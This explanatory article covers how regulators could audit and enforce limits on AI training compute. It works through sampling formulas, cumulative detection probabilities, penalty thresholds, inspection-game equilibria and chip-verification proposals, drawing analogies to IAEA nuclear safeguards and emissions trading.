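# Detection rates and audit frequencies for enforcing rules on AI computing power

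## What detection rates and audit frequencies measure

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence (AI), alongside data and algorithms. Training one of the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the chips perform. Several researchers have proposed that governments license, cap or audit the compute used for AI, because chips are physical objects and their output can be counted.

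Suppose a regulator requires a licence for every training run above a set number of FLOP. It has to decide how many audits to pay for each year and how large the fines should be. Both choices depend on how likely auditors are to catch a firm that breaks its licence, and how quickly. Moderate fines may be enough if auditors catch nearly every violation within weeks. If they catch only one in twenty, a fine has to be about twenty times the gain from cheating to make cheating unprofitable, and that may be more than a court would impose or a firm could pay.

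### What a compute rule controls

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons for regulating compute rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs need data centres big enough to notice, suppliers can withhold chips, operators can measure how much computing they have done, and only a handful of companies make the chips. The EU AI Act already uses a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", although *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which describes the provision, treats training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk.

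Some rules limit or register chips. Others limit how much computing power one operator can bring together in a cluster (any set of chips that works as a single system), often in FLOP per second. A third kind limits training compute, the total FLOP used to train one model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four name a threshold. Those four would ban training runs above ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and two of them also cap speed, at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second passes 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months, so a cap on speed also sets the shortest time in which a firm with one cluster can break a cap on the total.

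An auditor enforcing a rule on chips counts machines, while one enforcing a rule on training compute has to reconstruct what the machines did over past months, largely from records that the operator kept. That requires first deciding which computation in a model's development should count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats this question as unsettled, along with how to stop firms from gaming the answer. Sastry and colleagues' claim that computational power is easy to measure, report and verify is fair for operators who cooperate, but the tools for checking those who do not are much less ready.

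A firm can break a compute rule in three ways:

- **Overuse at a declared site.** The firm has reported the data centre and holds a permit, and runs more computation there than the permit allows.
- **Misreporting.** The firm reports the computation but describes it falsely, for example by booking a training run as routine service to customers.
- **An undeclared site.** The firm or state runs a data centre that it should have reported and did not.

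Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, make nearly the same distinctions. They start from nuclear inspectors' test of whether a declaration is correct (nothing in it is false) and complete (nothing is missing from it). They also note a simpler case, in which a firm honestly declares something the rules forbid and hopes nobody notices.

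Different violations leave different traces. If a power meter shows more electricity use than the declared work needs, that suggests overuse. Rerunning part of a declared training run can expose a false description. Neither method can find a data centre that inspectors don't know about, which takes satellites, chip sales records or informants. A detection rate for one kind of violation therefore can't be applied to another. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will exploit that part. A violator can also split the excess between a known site and a hidden one, keeping each part below the level that triggers a check. To counter this, Baker and colleagues propose setting the threshold for each check at, for example, half the level that matters overall.

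### Two permit proposals

Two proposals from early 2026 would combine a limit on compute with a market, and both borrow from carbon trading. Joel Christoph, a Fellow at Harvard Kennedy School working on the economics of AI governance (World Economic Forum, *Joel Christoph*), published his in February. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a regulator would decide which training runs count as high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them over a period, and issue tradable permits in units of compute. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and the result would scale the number of permits a run needs. As an invented example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP might need permits for 0.8 × 10²⁶ from a developer with strong safeguards and 1.5 × 10²⁶ from one with weak safeguards.

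The scheme relies on "stochastic audits and escalating penalties" for enforcement, meaning random checks and fines that rise with repeat violations. Christoph wants to make compliance cost less than evasion, rather than police every run as it happens. That is a reasonable aim, but whether a given scheme achieves it depends on the chance of detection, the audit rate and the size of the fine, and he gives none of the three. He points out that cloud companies already meter and bill computing by the hour, but a developer that owns its data centres measures its own use. The risk weighting also gives developers something else to lie about, because a developer that hides a weak safeguard from the evaluators needs fewer permits for the same run.

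In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) instead want AI companies to waste less computation, so as to cut emissions and help smaller firms compete. Their cap covers inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer its users, but not training, because they fear that capping training would damage research. Each company would receive free allowances according to the formula A = O × B × C, where O is the company's output in FLOP, B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and C is an adjustment the regulator can set for each company. Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later years. Those that exceed the limit would be "harshly penalized and taxed".

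Bornstein and Bedi support the scheme with a small economic model. A company gains from using more FLOP, with diminishing returns, and pays a cost *a* for each one. Once it can sell unused allowances at a price *b*, it also gives up *b* for each FLOP it uses, so its full cost rises to *a* + *b* and it uses less. If both costs are 0.01 and the exponent in their formula for diminishing returns is 1, the company's best choice falls from 10 units of computation to about 7. The result is correct within the model, which assumes no company can exceed the limit. A company that could exceed it undetected would sell all its allowances and keep using 10. Bornstein and Bedi describe no audit or monitoring step and give no detection probability. The regulator would also need to check what companies report, since a company gains by overstating its output when the regulator hands out allowances and by understating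 its power use when the regulator counts them.

### Six quantities that are easy to confuse

"A 60 percent detection rate" can mean several things. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 declared data centres and each month audits ten at random. Ten of the 100 are running twice the computation their permits allow, and will continue until someone stops them. An audit detects the excess at one of these sites 60 percent of the time, and wrongly reports a violation at an honest site 2 percent of the time.

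| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit frequency | How often a site, firm or chip gets a check, as visits per year or as the chance of a check in a period | 10% a month, or 1.2 visits a year |
| Per-audit detection rate | The chance that one check finds a violation that is present | 60% |
| Detection hazard | The rate, per month or year, at which inspectors find an ongoing violation | 6% a month |
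| Detection probability | The chance that inspectors find a violation of a stated size within a stated time | 31% within six months |
| False alarm rate | The chance that a check reports a violation where there is none | 2% |
| Compliance rate | The share of regulated parties on record as meeting the rule | About 97% after six months; the true share at the start was 90% |

The hazard, or the chance of catching a violator in a given month, is the audit frequency times the per-audit detection rate, which is 10 percent of 60 percent, or 6 percent. A violator therefore has a 94 percent chance of escaping detection in any one month and about a 69 percent chance of escaping it for six months, so the chance of detection within six months is about 31 percent. The 60 percent figure, which sounds the most reassuring, applies only to violators who are audited, and most will not have been audited within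 six months.

Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction. According to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, from the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK CEN, inspectors need to understand both the probability of selecting an item for a check and the probability of identifying a problem in it. Their sampling plans are meant to detect the loss of one significant quantity with a required probability. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb, for example 8 kg of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (2025) also has a time goal for detection, and reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter that the goal is one month for the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

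A detection probability is meaningful only for a stated size of violation and a stated period of time. Baker and colleagues warn that methods that rely on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise, so the 60 percent in the example might be 5 percent for a site that exceeds its permit by a tenth. A training run may last only a few months, and the example's detection probability over three months is 17 percent. An auditor who reads the logs a year later can still justify a fine, but by then the model exists, and the discovery may fall outside the response window, the time after a violation begins in which finding it still allows a useful response.

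The definition of an audit matters just as much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI developers, from a review over a limited period to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. Two regulators could report the same number of audits a year but have very different chances of finding violations if their audits were at opposite ends of this scale.

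False alarms also use up the budget, because each investigation takes staff away from the next random check. Over six months, the regulator in the example makes about 55 checks on honest sites and gets one false alarm from them, compared with three real finds. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an ambiguous result by first asking for clarification and then, if doubt remains, investigating that site more closely.

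### The missing denominator

After six months, this regulator has confirmed three violations and does not know about the other seven. A detection rate is the number of violations inspectors found divided by the number that took place, and the regulator knows only the first number. Its three cases could equally mean that three firms cheated and the audits caught them all, or that three hundred cheated and the audits missed nearly all of them. More cases next year would not settle the question, because cheating may have increased or the audits may have improved.

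A compliance rate has the same gap, since it counts undiscovered violators as compliant. It is even less reliable when it is based mainly on firms' own reports. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that recent AI rules in the EU, the United States and China include self-reporting requirements, but argues that outside checks are still needed.

Four kinds of evidence partly avoid the problem. One is a seeded test, in which someone plants violations, or picks cases whose answer is already known, and counts how many the inspectors find. Koopmanschap and Barten report such a test on satellite images, in which a classifier recognised every known data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The denominator is reliable because the data centres were already known, but their owners were not hiding them, so a rate from such a test probably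 overstates the chance of detecting a disguised site.

In a repeat audit, a second team checks what the first team has already checked. If the second team finds ten violations and the first team had already found six of them, the first team's detection rate is about 60 percent. This estimate holds only if the teams work independently and don't tend to miss the same violations. Violations hidden from both teams appear in neither count, so the estimate would overstate the detection rate.

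With independent measurement, someone outside the firm measures the quantity the firm reports, or one closely tied to it. In figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million are a rough upper limit on how much hardware could be hidden, but not a measure of cheating, since many belong to smaller companies with nothing to hide.

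Some violations are discovered years later through a defector, a leak or an inspection, and investigators can then work out how long earlier checks had missed them. Iran is a current example. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board refers to undeclared locations where the agency detected nuclear material. The IAEA wrote *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) in response to the board's request for a full account of past and present questions. Such cases provide actual delays between violation and discovery, but an average taken from them will be too short because it leaves out violations that have never been discovered.

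### Why nuclear safeguards and emissions trading

Writers on compute rules usually compare them to two older systems, nuclear safeguards and emissions trading. They choose safeguards because AI chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, physical and hard to make, and emissions trading because compute, like carbon dioxide, can be metered. Nuclear safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to verify that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied them in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, or a little over two per location. In an emissions trading system, a government caps the total pollution from a group of firms and issues tradable allowances, and each firm must hold enough of them to cover what it emits.

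Nuclear inspectors worry about violations by states, which have secret services and territory to hide things in, and one missed violation may let a state build a bomb. There have been few such cases, so the record consists of targets that the inspectors set for themselves and a few case histories. Emissions regulators, by contrast, deal with thousands of firms that report metered or calculated output every year. One firm's cheating adds little to total emissions, and the large number of firms allows regulators to estimate rates, although the total number of violations is unknown.

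Compute rules would fall between them. As in emissions trading, the quantity is metered and most of the regulated parties are companies, but there are few parties and a single violation could do great harm. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies are capable of a frontier training run, and that each makes one or two a year. With so few runs, a regulator could audit every declared one, so audit frequency would matter less than it does in emissions trading. Most of the uncertainty would be about how much a single audit finds and whether anyone is training at a site the regulator does not know about.

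## The mathematics of sampling, inspection and penalties

An auditor who visits a data centre with thousands of servers can open only some of them, so even a single audit is a sample. The chance of finding an altered server depends on how many the operator has altered and how many the auditor opens. Similar reasoning gives the chance of detection over a series of audits, and that chance determines the smallest fine that makes cheating unprofitable on average.

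### How many items to check

Suppose a site has N servers and the operator has altered D of them, for example by removing chips or disabling the software that logs their work. The auditor opens n servers at random and always recognises an altered one. Any particular altered server has a chance of n/N of falling into the sample and a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of it. The chance that all D stay out, so that the auditor finds nothing, is therefore about

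(1 − n/N)^D

Let β be the chance of a complete miss that the auditor is willing to accept. Setting the expression equal to β and solving for n gives the sampling rule:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

For a site with 1,000 servers, ten of them altered, the rule gives these sample sizes:

| Chance of finding at least one altered server | β | Servers to open |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 206 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 67 |
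| 20% | 0.8 | 22 |

The rule asks for slightly more servers than necessary, because an auditor doesn't open the same server twice and each clean one raises the chance that the next breaks the rules. An exact calculation gives 205 servers instead of 206. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* (Krieger and Burr) says that the IAEA's formula for nuclear inspections also approximates the exact probability of selecting at least one defective item.

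The IAEA sets D at the number of defective items that would yield a significant quantity of nuclear material, and a compute regulator could do something similar. If an unlicensed training run needs at least 80 chips and each server holds eight, the regulator can set D at 10 servers.

The sample size depends heavily on D, the number of altered servers. With one altered server among 1,000, the auditor has to open 900 to have a 90 percent chance of finding it, while with 100 altered servers 23 are enough. A cheater therefore does best to alter as few machines as possible. The cheater could also make many small changes that are hard to recognise, in which case the auditor may open an altered server and miss the change. If the auditor spots only 60 percent of the altered servers it opens, the sample needed for a 90 percent chance of detection when 10 servers are altered grows from 206 to about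 343.

### Repeated audits

The calculation for the earlier example of 100 data centres works for any audit schedule. If q is the chance that a site gets an audit in a given period and d the per-audit detection rate, a violator escapes one period with probability 1 − qd and T periods in a row with probability (1 − qd)^T. The cumulative detection probability is therefore

1 − (1 − qd)^T

In that example, with q at 10 percent a month and d at 60 percent, the chance of detection is 31 percent after six months and doesn't reach 90 percent until the thirty-eighth month. To catch 90 percent of violators within six months at the same d, a regulator would need a 53 percent chance of auditing each site each month. To do it within three months, it would need an 89 percent chance. It couldn't do it within two months even by auditing every site monthly, because two audits that each find 60 percent of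 violations find only 84 percent between them.

Audits don't have to come once a month, and some ways of catching a violator, such as a tip from an employee, can happen on any day. Suppose an ongoing violation has a detection hazard of m per month and lasts for a window of w months. Dividing the window into k short steps gives a chance of escape of (1 − mw/k)^k, and as the steps get shorter this approaches e^(−mw). The continuous form is therefore

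1 − e^(−mw)

For m = 0.06 and w = 6 it gives 30 percent, close to the result from the monthly version. The average wait before detection is 1/m, or nearly 17 months. Hazards from separate sources add up. If audits contribute 0.06 a month, power readings 0.03 and informants 0.02 (all invented numbers), the total is 0.11 and the chance of detection within six months rises to 48 percent.

Both formulas assume independence, meaning that a violation that has escaped one audit is as likely as any other to be caught by the next, but this is often false. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing on US export controls, describes how smugglers can pass an inspection by showing non-working replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. An auditor who counts servers and checks labels will accept a good replica on the sixth visit just as on the first.

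Two regulators could both have a per-audit detection rate of 60 percent for different reasons. At one, each audit has a 60 percent chance of finding any violation. At the other, audits always find 60 percent of the methods of cheating and never find the remaining 40 percent. A single round of audits looks the same at both, but further rounds help only the first regulator:

| Audits of the same violator | Each audit is a fresh chance | The same 40% of violations escape every audit |
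|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 60% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 60% |

In general, if a share s of violations is invisible to the audit method, cumulative detection cannot exceed 1 − s, however many audits the regulator pays for. The share s will grow as firms learn which methods pass and use them, so the 60 percent will fall. The money for a seventh identical audit would be better spent on a different kind of check, such as making a sample of servers run a computation that a replica couldn't.

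### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a firm gains G by breaking the rule and the regulator catches it with probability p. If caught, the firm loses the gain and pays a fine F. If not, it keeps G. Its expected profit from cheating is (1 − p)G − pF, and complying brings it nothing extra, so complying pays when

F ≥ G(1 − p)/p

A regulator can't always take the gain away. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that once someone has trained a model illegally, others can copy it without detection. If a firm keeps its gain G even when caught, its expected profit is G − pF, where p is the probability of being caught and F is the fine. The fine therefore has to be at least G/p for that profit to be zero or less.

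| Detection probability p | Smallest fine if the firm loses its gain (F/G) | Smallest fine if the firm keeps its gain (F/G) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 20 |

The p in this table covers the whole period in which a court can still punish the firm. That period may last years, so p can be far higher than the chance of finding the violation within the response window.

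This approach goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain against what they can expect to lose. On this view, a regulator can make up for rare audits with heavy penalties. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives a recent version in which loan applicants can fake their stated assets at a cost of 0.2 or earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6. An applicant caught faking ends up 2 units worse off than one who gets the loan. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected cost of faking is 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40 percent chance, it rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

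Taken literally, the formula implies that an enforcer should run almost no audits and set ruinous fines, since audits cost money and threats cost almost nothing. However, audits sometimes accuse the innocent, and a ruinous fine then does great harm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an enforcer who doesn't bear that harm prefers severe penalties with little detection, while a planner who counts it prefers milder penalties with more detection. They also find that when violators differ in what they stand to lose, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them, so a little remaining cheating doesn't prove that the audits have failed.

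Fines are also limited in practice, because the law may cap them and a firm can't pay more than it owns. If F is the most a firm can pay, the condition becomes a minimum probability of detection, p ≥ G/(G + F). A start-up worth $500 million that could gain $2 billion from an illegal training run complies only if it expects at least an 80 percent chance of being caught, even if the law allows larger fines. G is also hard to estimate. A company that believes it is close to a decisive lead over its rivals may value one run at more than the company's present worth.

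Nobody can fine a state in the ordinary sense. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition for arms control, replacing the fine with whatever a state loses when others find it in breach. The inspecting body doesn't control that loss, which depends on how other governments react. If the loss is small compared with the gain from a breach, only a very high chance of detection will deter the state.

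### The inspection game

So far the audit rate has been fixed, but inspectors and violators respond to each other. Audits waste money when nobody cheats, but without any audits everyone gains by cheating. Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections. Avenhaus, who developed parts of the later theory with M. J. Canty and others, introduces the theory using the example of ticket checks on public transport in Munich.

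The operator decides whether to check a passenger, and the passenger decides whether to buy a ticket. Say a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and a check costs the operator €1.50 (the amounts are invented). The four possible results are:

| | Passenger pays | Passenger doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator checks** | Operator +1.50, passenger −3 | Operator +58.50, passenger −60 |
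| **Operator doesn't check** | Operator +3, passenger −3 | Operator 0, passenger 0 |

In every cell of this table, one side would do better by switching. A passenger who expects a check buys a ticket, an operator who expects the passenger to have a ticket saves money by not checking, and a passenger who expects no check travels without a ticket. The game's only equilibrium is therefore one in which both sides choose at random.

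To find the equilibrium, look for the rates at which neither side gains by switching. A passenger is indifferent when the expected fine equals the fare. If p is the chance of a check, that means 60p = 3, so the operator checks 5 percent of passengers. The operator is indifferent when a check earns back its cost. If x is the share of passengers without tickets, that means 60x = 1.50, so 2.5 percent travel without paying. In general:

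- check rate = fare ÷ fine
- cheating rate = cost of a check ÷ fine

The check rate depends only on what the passenger stands to gain or lose, and the cheating rate depends only on what the operator stands to gain or lose. Cheaper checks therefore reduce cheating without changing how often the operator checks, while doubling the fine halves both rates. The €60 fine is 20 times the fare, which is the multiple needed at p = 0.05 when a violator keeps the gain, according to the penalty table.

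In equilibrium the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. But a newspaper reported in 1997 that Munich's treasurer was complaining that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, even though, by Avenhaus's account, the check rate was roughly what the model recommends. He suggests that regular fare-dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors, so the checks were no longer random for the people who mattered most. He adds that inspectors paid too little attention to differences in how often and when people travel.

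A transport company can tolerate 2.5 percent of passengers cheating, but an arms inspector wants no cheating, and in Avenhaus's second model the inspector's first priority is to deter it. If inspections never raise false alarms and the penalty exceeds the threshold derived above, the state complies. This no longer holds when false alarms are possible. A false alarm harms both sides, so an inspector who is sure of compliance would rather not inspect, and a state that expects no inspection gains by cheating. Both sides therefore choose at random again. With the earlier detection rate of 60 percent and false alarm rate of 2 percent, and an inspector who gives a catch ten times the weight of a false alarm, the state cheats about 0.3 percent of the time according to Avenhaus's formula.

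The inspector can deter cheating by committing in advance. In this version of the game, the inspector always inspects and announces how sensitive the test will be. A more sensitive test catches more violations but raises more false alarms, so the inspector picks the least sensitive setting at which the state no longer gains by cheating. If the state believes the announcement, it complies. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership and regard it as a natural fit for inspections. A compute regulator could commit similarly through a law that fixes its audit rate and budget, which would keep it from cutting audits after a few years without detected violations.

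Officials and political scientists have often objected that such models assume a state will break a treaty it has just ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is stable without working out what a state would gain by breaking the treaty.

### Why visits should come at random

A regulator can publish how often it audits and still keep the dates secret. Suppose it visits each data centre on 1 March every year and sees only what the machines are doing that day. A firm that starts a three-month training run on 2 March can finish before the next visit and avoid detection. If the regulator picks the date at random, the visit has a 25 percent chance of falling within the run. If logs survived until the next visit, the date would matter less to whether the regulator finds the run, but would still affect how soon.

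Avenhaus's third model quantifies the value of surprise. In it, a thorough audit at the end of each year always finds any violation, and one lighter visit during the year can find it earlier. The violator gains more with each day before detection. For simplicity, we assume that the lighter visit never misses a violation or raises a false alarm.

If the violator can wait for the visit before starting, the inspector's best date is the middle of the year. A violation that starts on the first day then lasts six months, as does one that starts just after the visit. If the violator must choose a start date without knowing when the visit will come, the inspector does better by picking a date at random from the first 7.6 months. Later visits add little because the year-end audit would soon find the violation anyway. Under this plan, a violation lasts at most 4.4 months on average, whenever it starts.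 The penalty needed for deterrence falls in proportion, from 50 percent of a year's gain to 37 percent.

Surprise helps less when each visit catches fewer violations. If the lighter visit catches only 60 percent of them, the two averages are 7.5 and 6.6 months. Avenhaus also warns against applying results from one version of the game to another, because changing only what the violator can observe changes the best plan from a fixed date to a random one.

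### Watching past violators more closely

When the law caps fines at a low level, a regulator can use more frequent inspections as part of the punishment. The economist Winston Harrington showed this in 1988, while trying to explain why many firms obeyed pollution rules even though inspectors came rarely and seldom fined anyone. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups based on their records and inspects one group more often than the other. A firm caught cheating moves to the group inspected more often, and can return by passing inspections there.

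In a simplified version with invented numbers, the regulator inspects 5 percent of the light group and 50 percent of the heavy group each month. It moves one in ten of the heavy-group firms that pass inspection back to the light group. A firm gains one unit a month by cheating, and the fine can't exceed one unit. Firms caught cheating in the light group pay no fine and only move to the heavy group.

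A firm in the heavy group gains 1 by cheating and faces an expected fine of 0.5, so the fine alone won't deter it. By cheating, it also gives up its 5 percent monthly chance of returning to the light group, where it could cheat with little risk. That return is worth about 10 units to a patient firm, because two firms that start in different groups take about ten months on average to end up in the same one, and until then one cheats freely while the other bears the cost of complying. Five percent of 10 is another 0.5, so the two losses together equal the gain from cheating, which makes complying just worthwhile.

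Firms in this example spend about half their time in each group, so the regulator inspects an average of 27.5 percent of them a month. If it inspected every firm at that rate and kept the same fine, all of them would cheat all the time. It would need a fine 3.6 times as large to deter them. Springborn, Lindsay and Epanchin-Niell apply the idea, which they call "enforcement leverage", to border inspections of imported live animals.

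The drawback is that firms in the light group cheat. In a sense the scheme relies on this, because firms in the heavy group comply partly for the chance to cheat later in the light group. This may be acceptable for a pollutant, but it suits large training runs much less well, because a single violation can do great harm. Targeting could still help with smaller breaches, such as late or careless reports.

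### Sampling chips

Shavit's 2023 proposal is an early, detailed attempt to apply sampling to AI chips. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the fingerprints. The operator would then have to produce a training record that reproduces each fingerprint. One chip with a fingerprint from an illegal run would be enough to expose the run.

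The chance that one draw finds such a chip is the share of the operator's chips that took part in the run, times the chance that a chip saved a fingerprint during it. Shavit assumes one fingerprint every ten days on average, so a chip that has worked on the run for a month holds at least one with 95 percent probability. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would keep 314 of NVIDIA's H100 chips busy for a year. If the operator owns 100,000 such chips, the chance per draw is 0.314 percent times 0.95, or about 0.3 percent, and 90 percent detection takes 771 inspections a year. Shavit gives the following numbers for that detection level, using two older language models and two projected ones:

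| Training run | Size in FLOP | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Larger projected model | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easy to find this way because they occupy many chips for a long time. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer would lower the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, because inspectors would have more months in which to sample one of them. Using more chips for a shorter time would raise the chance of detection. Several companies could also share a run, each contributing only a few chips. Inspectors could respond by treating all companies as one pool, and the last column of the table shows how much more work that would take.

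A fingerprint taken before a run passes the legal limit cannot prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped the run at that point. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies to runs of at least twice the limit. A regulator that wants to catch a run before it reaches the limit has to set its working threshold well below the limit and sample continuously.

For a worldwide scheme, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a 10²⁵ FLOP run among them would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the scheme would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The stock of leading chips has since grown to about 20 million by Epoch AI's count, which would double the number of inspectors needed. The scheme also needs security features that many existing chips lack.

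Other proposals would check only whether a chip is still with its registered owner, in order to stop smuggling to China. Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023), in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, should keep a register of exported chips and check 5,000 of them a year. They put the cost at under $5 million a year. Three months later the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a fuller version, in which owners could post the selected chips to a nearby US government office. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) gives the number of checks as

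ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

where S is the number of chips in the register, N the number of missing chips worth detecting and p the required confidence. For a million chips, 10,000 of them missing, and 90 percent confidence, the result is 229. The missing share is 1 percent, the same as for the ten altered servers among 1,000, where the sample was 206. A stock a thousand times larger hardly changes the answer as long as the share stays the same.

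To reach this confidence in any six-month period, BIS would need about 460 checks a year for a million chips and about 5,000 for ten million. CNAS estimates the cost at $10.9 million a year for 500 checks and $11.8 million for 5,000, which is more than twice the earlier estimate for the same number of checks. Most of the money, $9.9 million, pays for 33 staff, who would be mostly idle under the smaller programme.

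### Visiting sites instead of chips

CNAS's sample would detect large-scale smuggling, but any one chip would have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being checked in six months. An inspector who visits a data centre can check many chips at once. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald's proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would require importers of AI chips to hire private auditors accredited by BIS. BIS itself carries out only about 1,500 checks a year on all the goods it controls. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often.

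The published summary of the proposal gives neither the sizes of the sites nor the chance that a visit finds a missing chip. A simple reconstruction shows what the estimate needs. The figures that follow are arithmetic on assumed rules, not Grunewald's own calculation. Seventy visits a month make 420 in six months. Suppose the auditors draw the site for each visit at random, with a probability equal to its share of the million chips, and always notice a diversion when they come. A site with k chips then gets at least one visit with probability

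1 − (1 − k/1,000,000)^420

| Chips at the site | Chance of a visit within six months |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 34% |
| 7,100 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 98.5% |

The estimate of 95 percent therefore holds if the chips sit in sites of about 7,100 each, or in a mix of sizes that gives the same result. If half of them were in sites of 1,000 and the rest in very large ones, the chance for a random chip would fall to about 67 percent. A smuggler who can choose would buy through small sites, where the chance is lowest. Auditors could do better by never visiting a site twice in the same six months, since 420 visits would cover 420 different sites. But an operator who had just been visited would know that it was safe until the next six-month period.

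The length of the window matters as much as the number of chips. The site with 7,100 chips has a 95 percent chance of a visit in six months, but only 78 percent in three and 39 percent in one. Detection also depends on what auditors notice. Under the proposal, they count the servers and look closely at a few. If each visit has an independent 60 percent chance of finding a diversion, the six-month figure for this site falls from 95 to 83 percent. If the same 40 percent of diversions pass every visit, as good replicas might, it falls to 57 percent.

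Grunewald estimates the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, which is 0.005 percent of their purchase price, or roughly $3,000 a visit. Grunewald regards this as an upper limit because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes visits as effective but labour-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. A cheaper first step would be to measure how long a chip takes to answer signals from servers at known locations, which puts an upper limit on its distance from them, and to send someone when the result looks wrong. The accreditation system that private auditors would need does not yet exist.

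## Nuclear safeguards at declared facilities

The IAEA has inspected nuclear plants for more than sixty years, and it plans its samples with the same formula that an auditor can use to decide how many servers to inspect. At a declared site, the inspectors know where to go, and they check whether the material the operator claims to hold is there.

### Checking the operator's accounts

The operator divides its plant into material balance areas, zones in which it can measure all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays. It records each receipt and shipment, and usually takes a full inventory once a year. Under the standard agreement, which the IAEA explains in the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the state reports changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred, and a complete balance within 30 days of the inventory.

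Inspectors check that the plant's books agree with those reports, and then compare the books with the material. At most reactors and storage sites, the material comes as separate items, such as fuel assemblies or drums. Inspectors count the items, identify them and measure a random sample. The books for such a site should balance exactly, so even one missing assembly warrants investigation. At plants that dissolve, convert or press the material in bulk, inspectors weigh containers and send small samples to a laboratory, and some difference between the books and the material is normal.

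An operator could replace a whole drum with a dummy, remove half of its contents, or skim off a few percent. A quick radiation measurement will usually expose a dummy, but detecting skimming requires precise weighing and laboratory analysis. The agency therefore gives many of the sampled items a quick test and a few a precise one.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor facilities between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact, inspectors may not need to measure the contents again. Some reactors, for example, now run for 18 months between refuellings, so inspectors can't look inside every year. They rely on a seal until the operator next opens the reactor, then check the fuel in the core.

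### Announced and short-notice visits

The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere. In a week, an operator could borrow material from a neighbouring plant to hide a shortfall. The agency can counter this by inspecting both plants at the same time, and it may make some routine inspections without notice.

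At plants that make reactor fuel, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects at short notice and on random dates. The operator sends its figures for receipts, production and shipments, often daily, to a secure electronic mailbox. It must send them before it knows whether an inspector is coming, and it can't change them once one arrives. Any transfer of material could therefore be checked, although inspectors see only some of them. For a data centre, the equivalent would be a log of each day's computation that the operator files the same evening and cannot edit.

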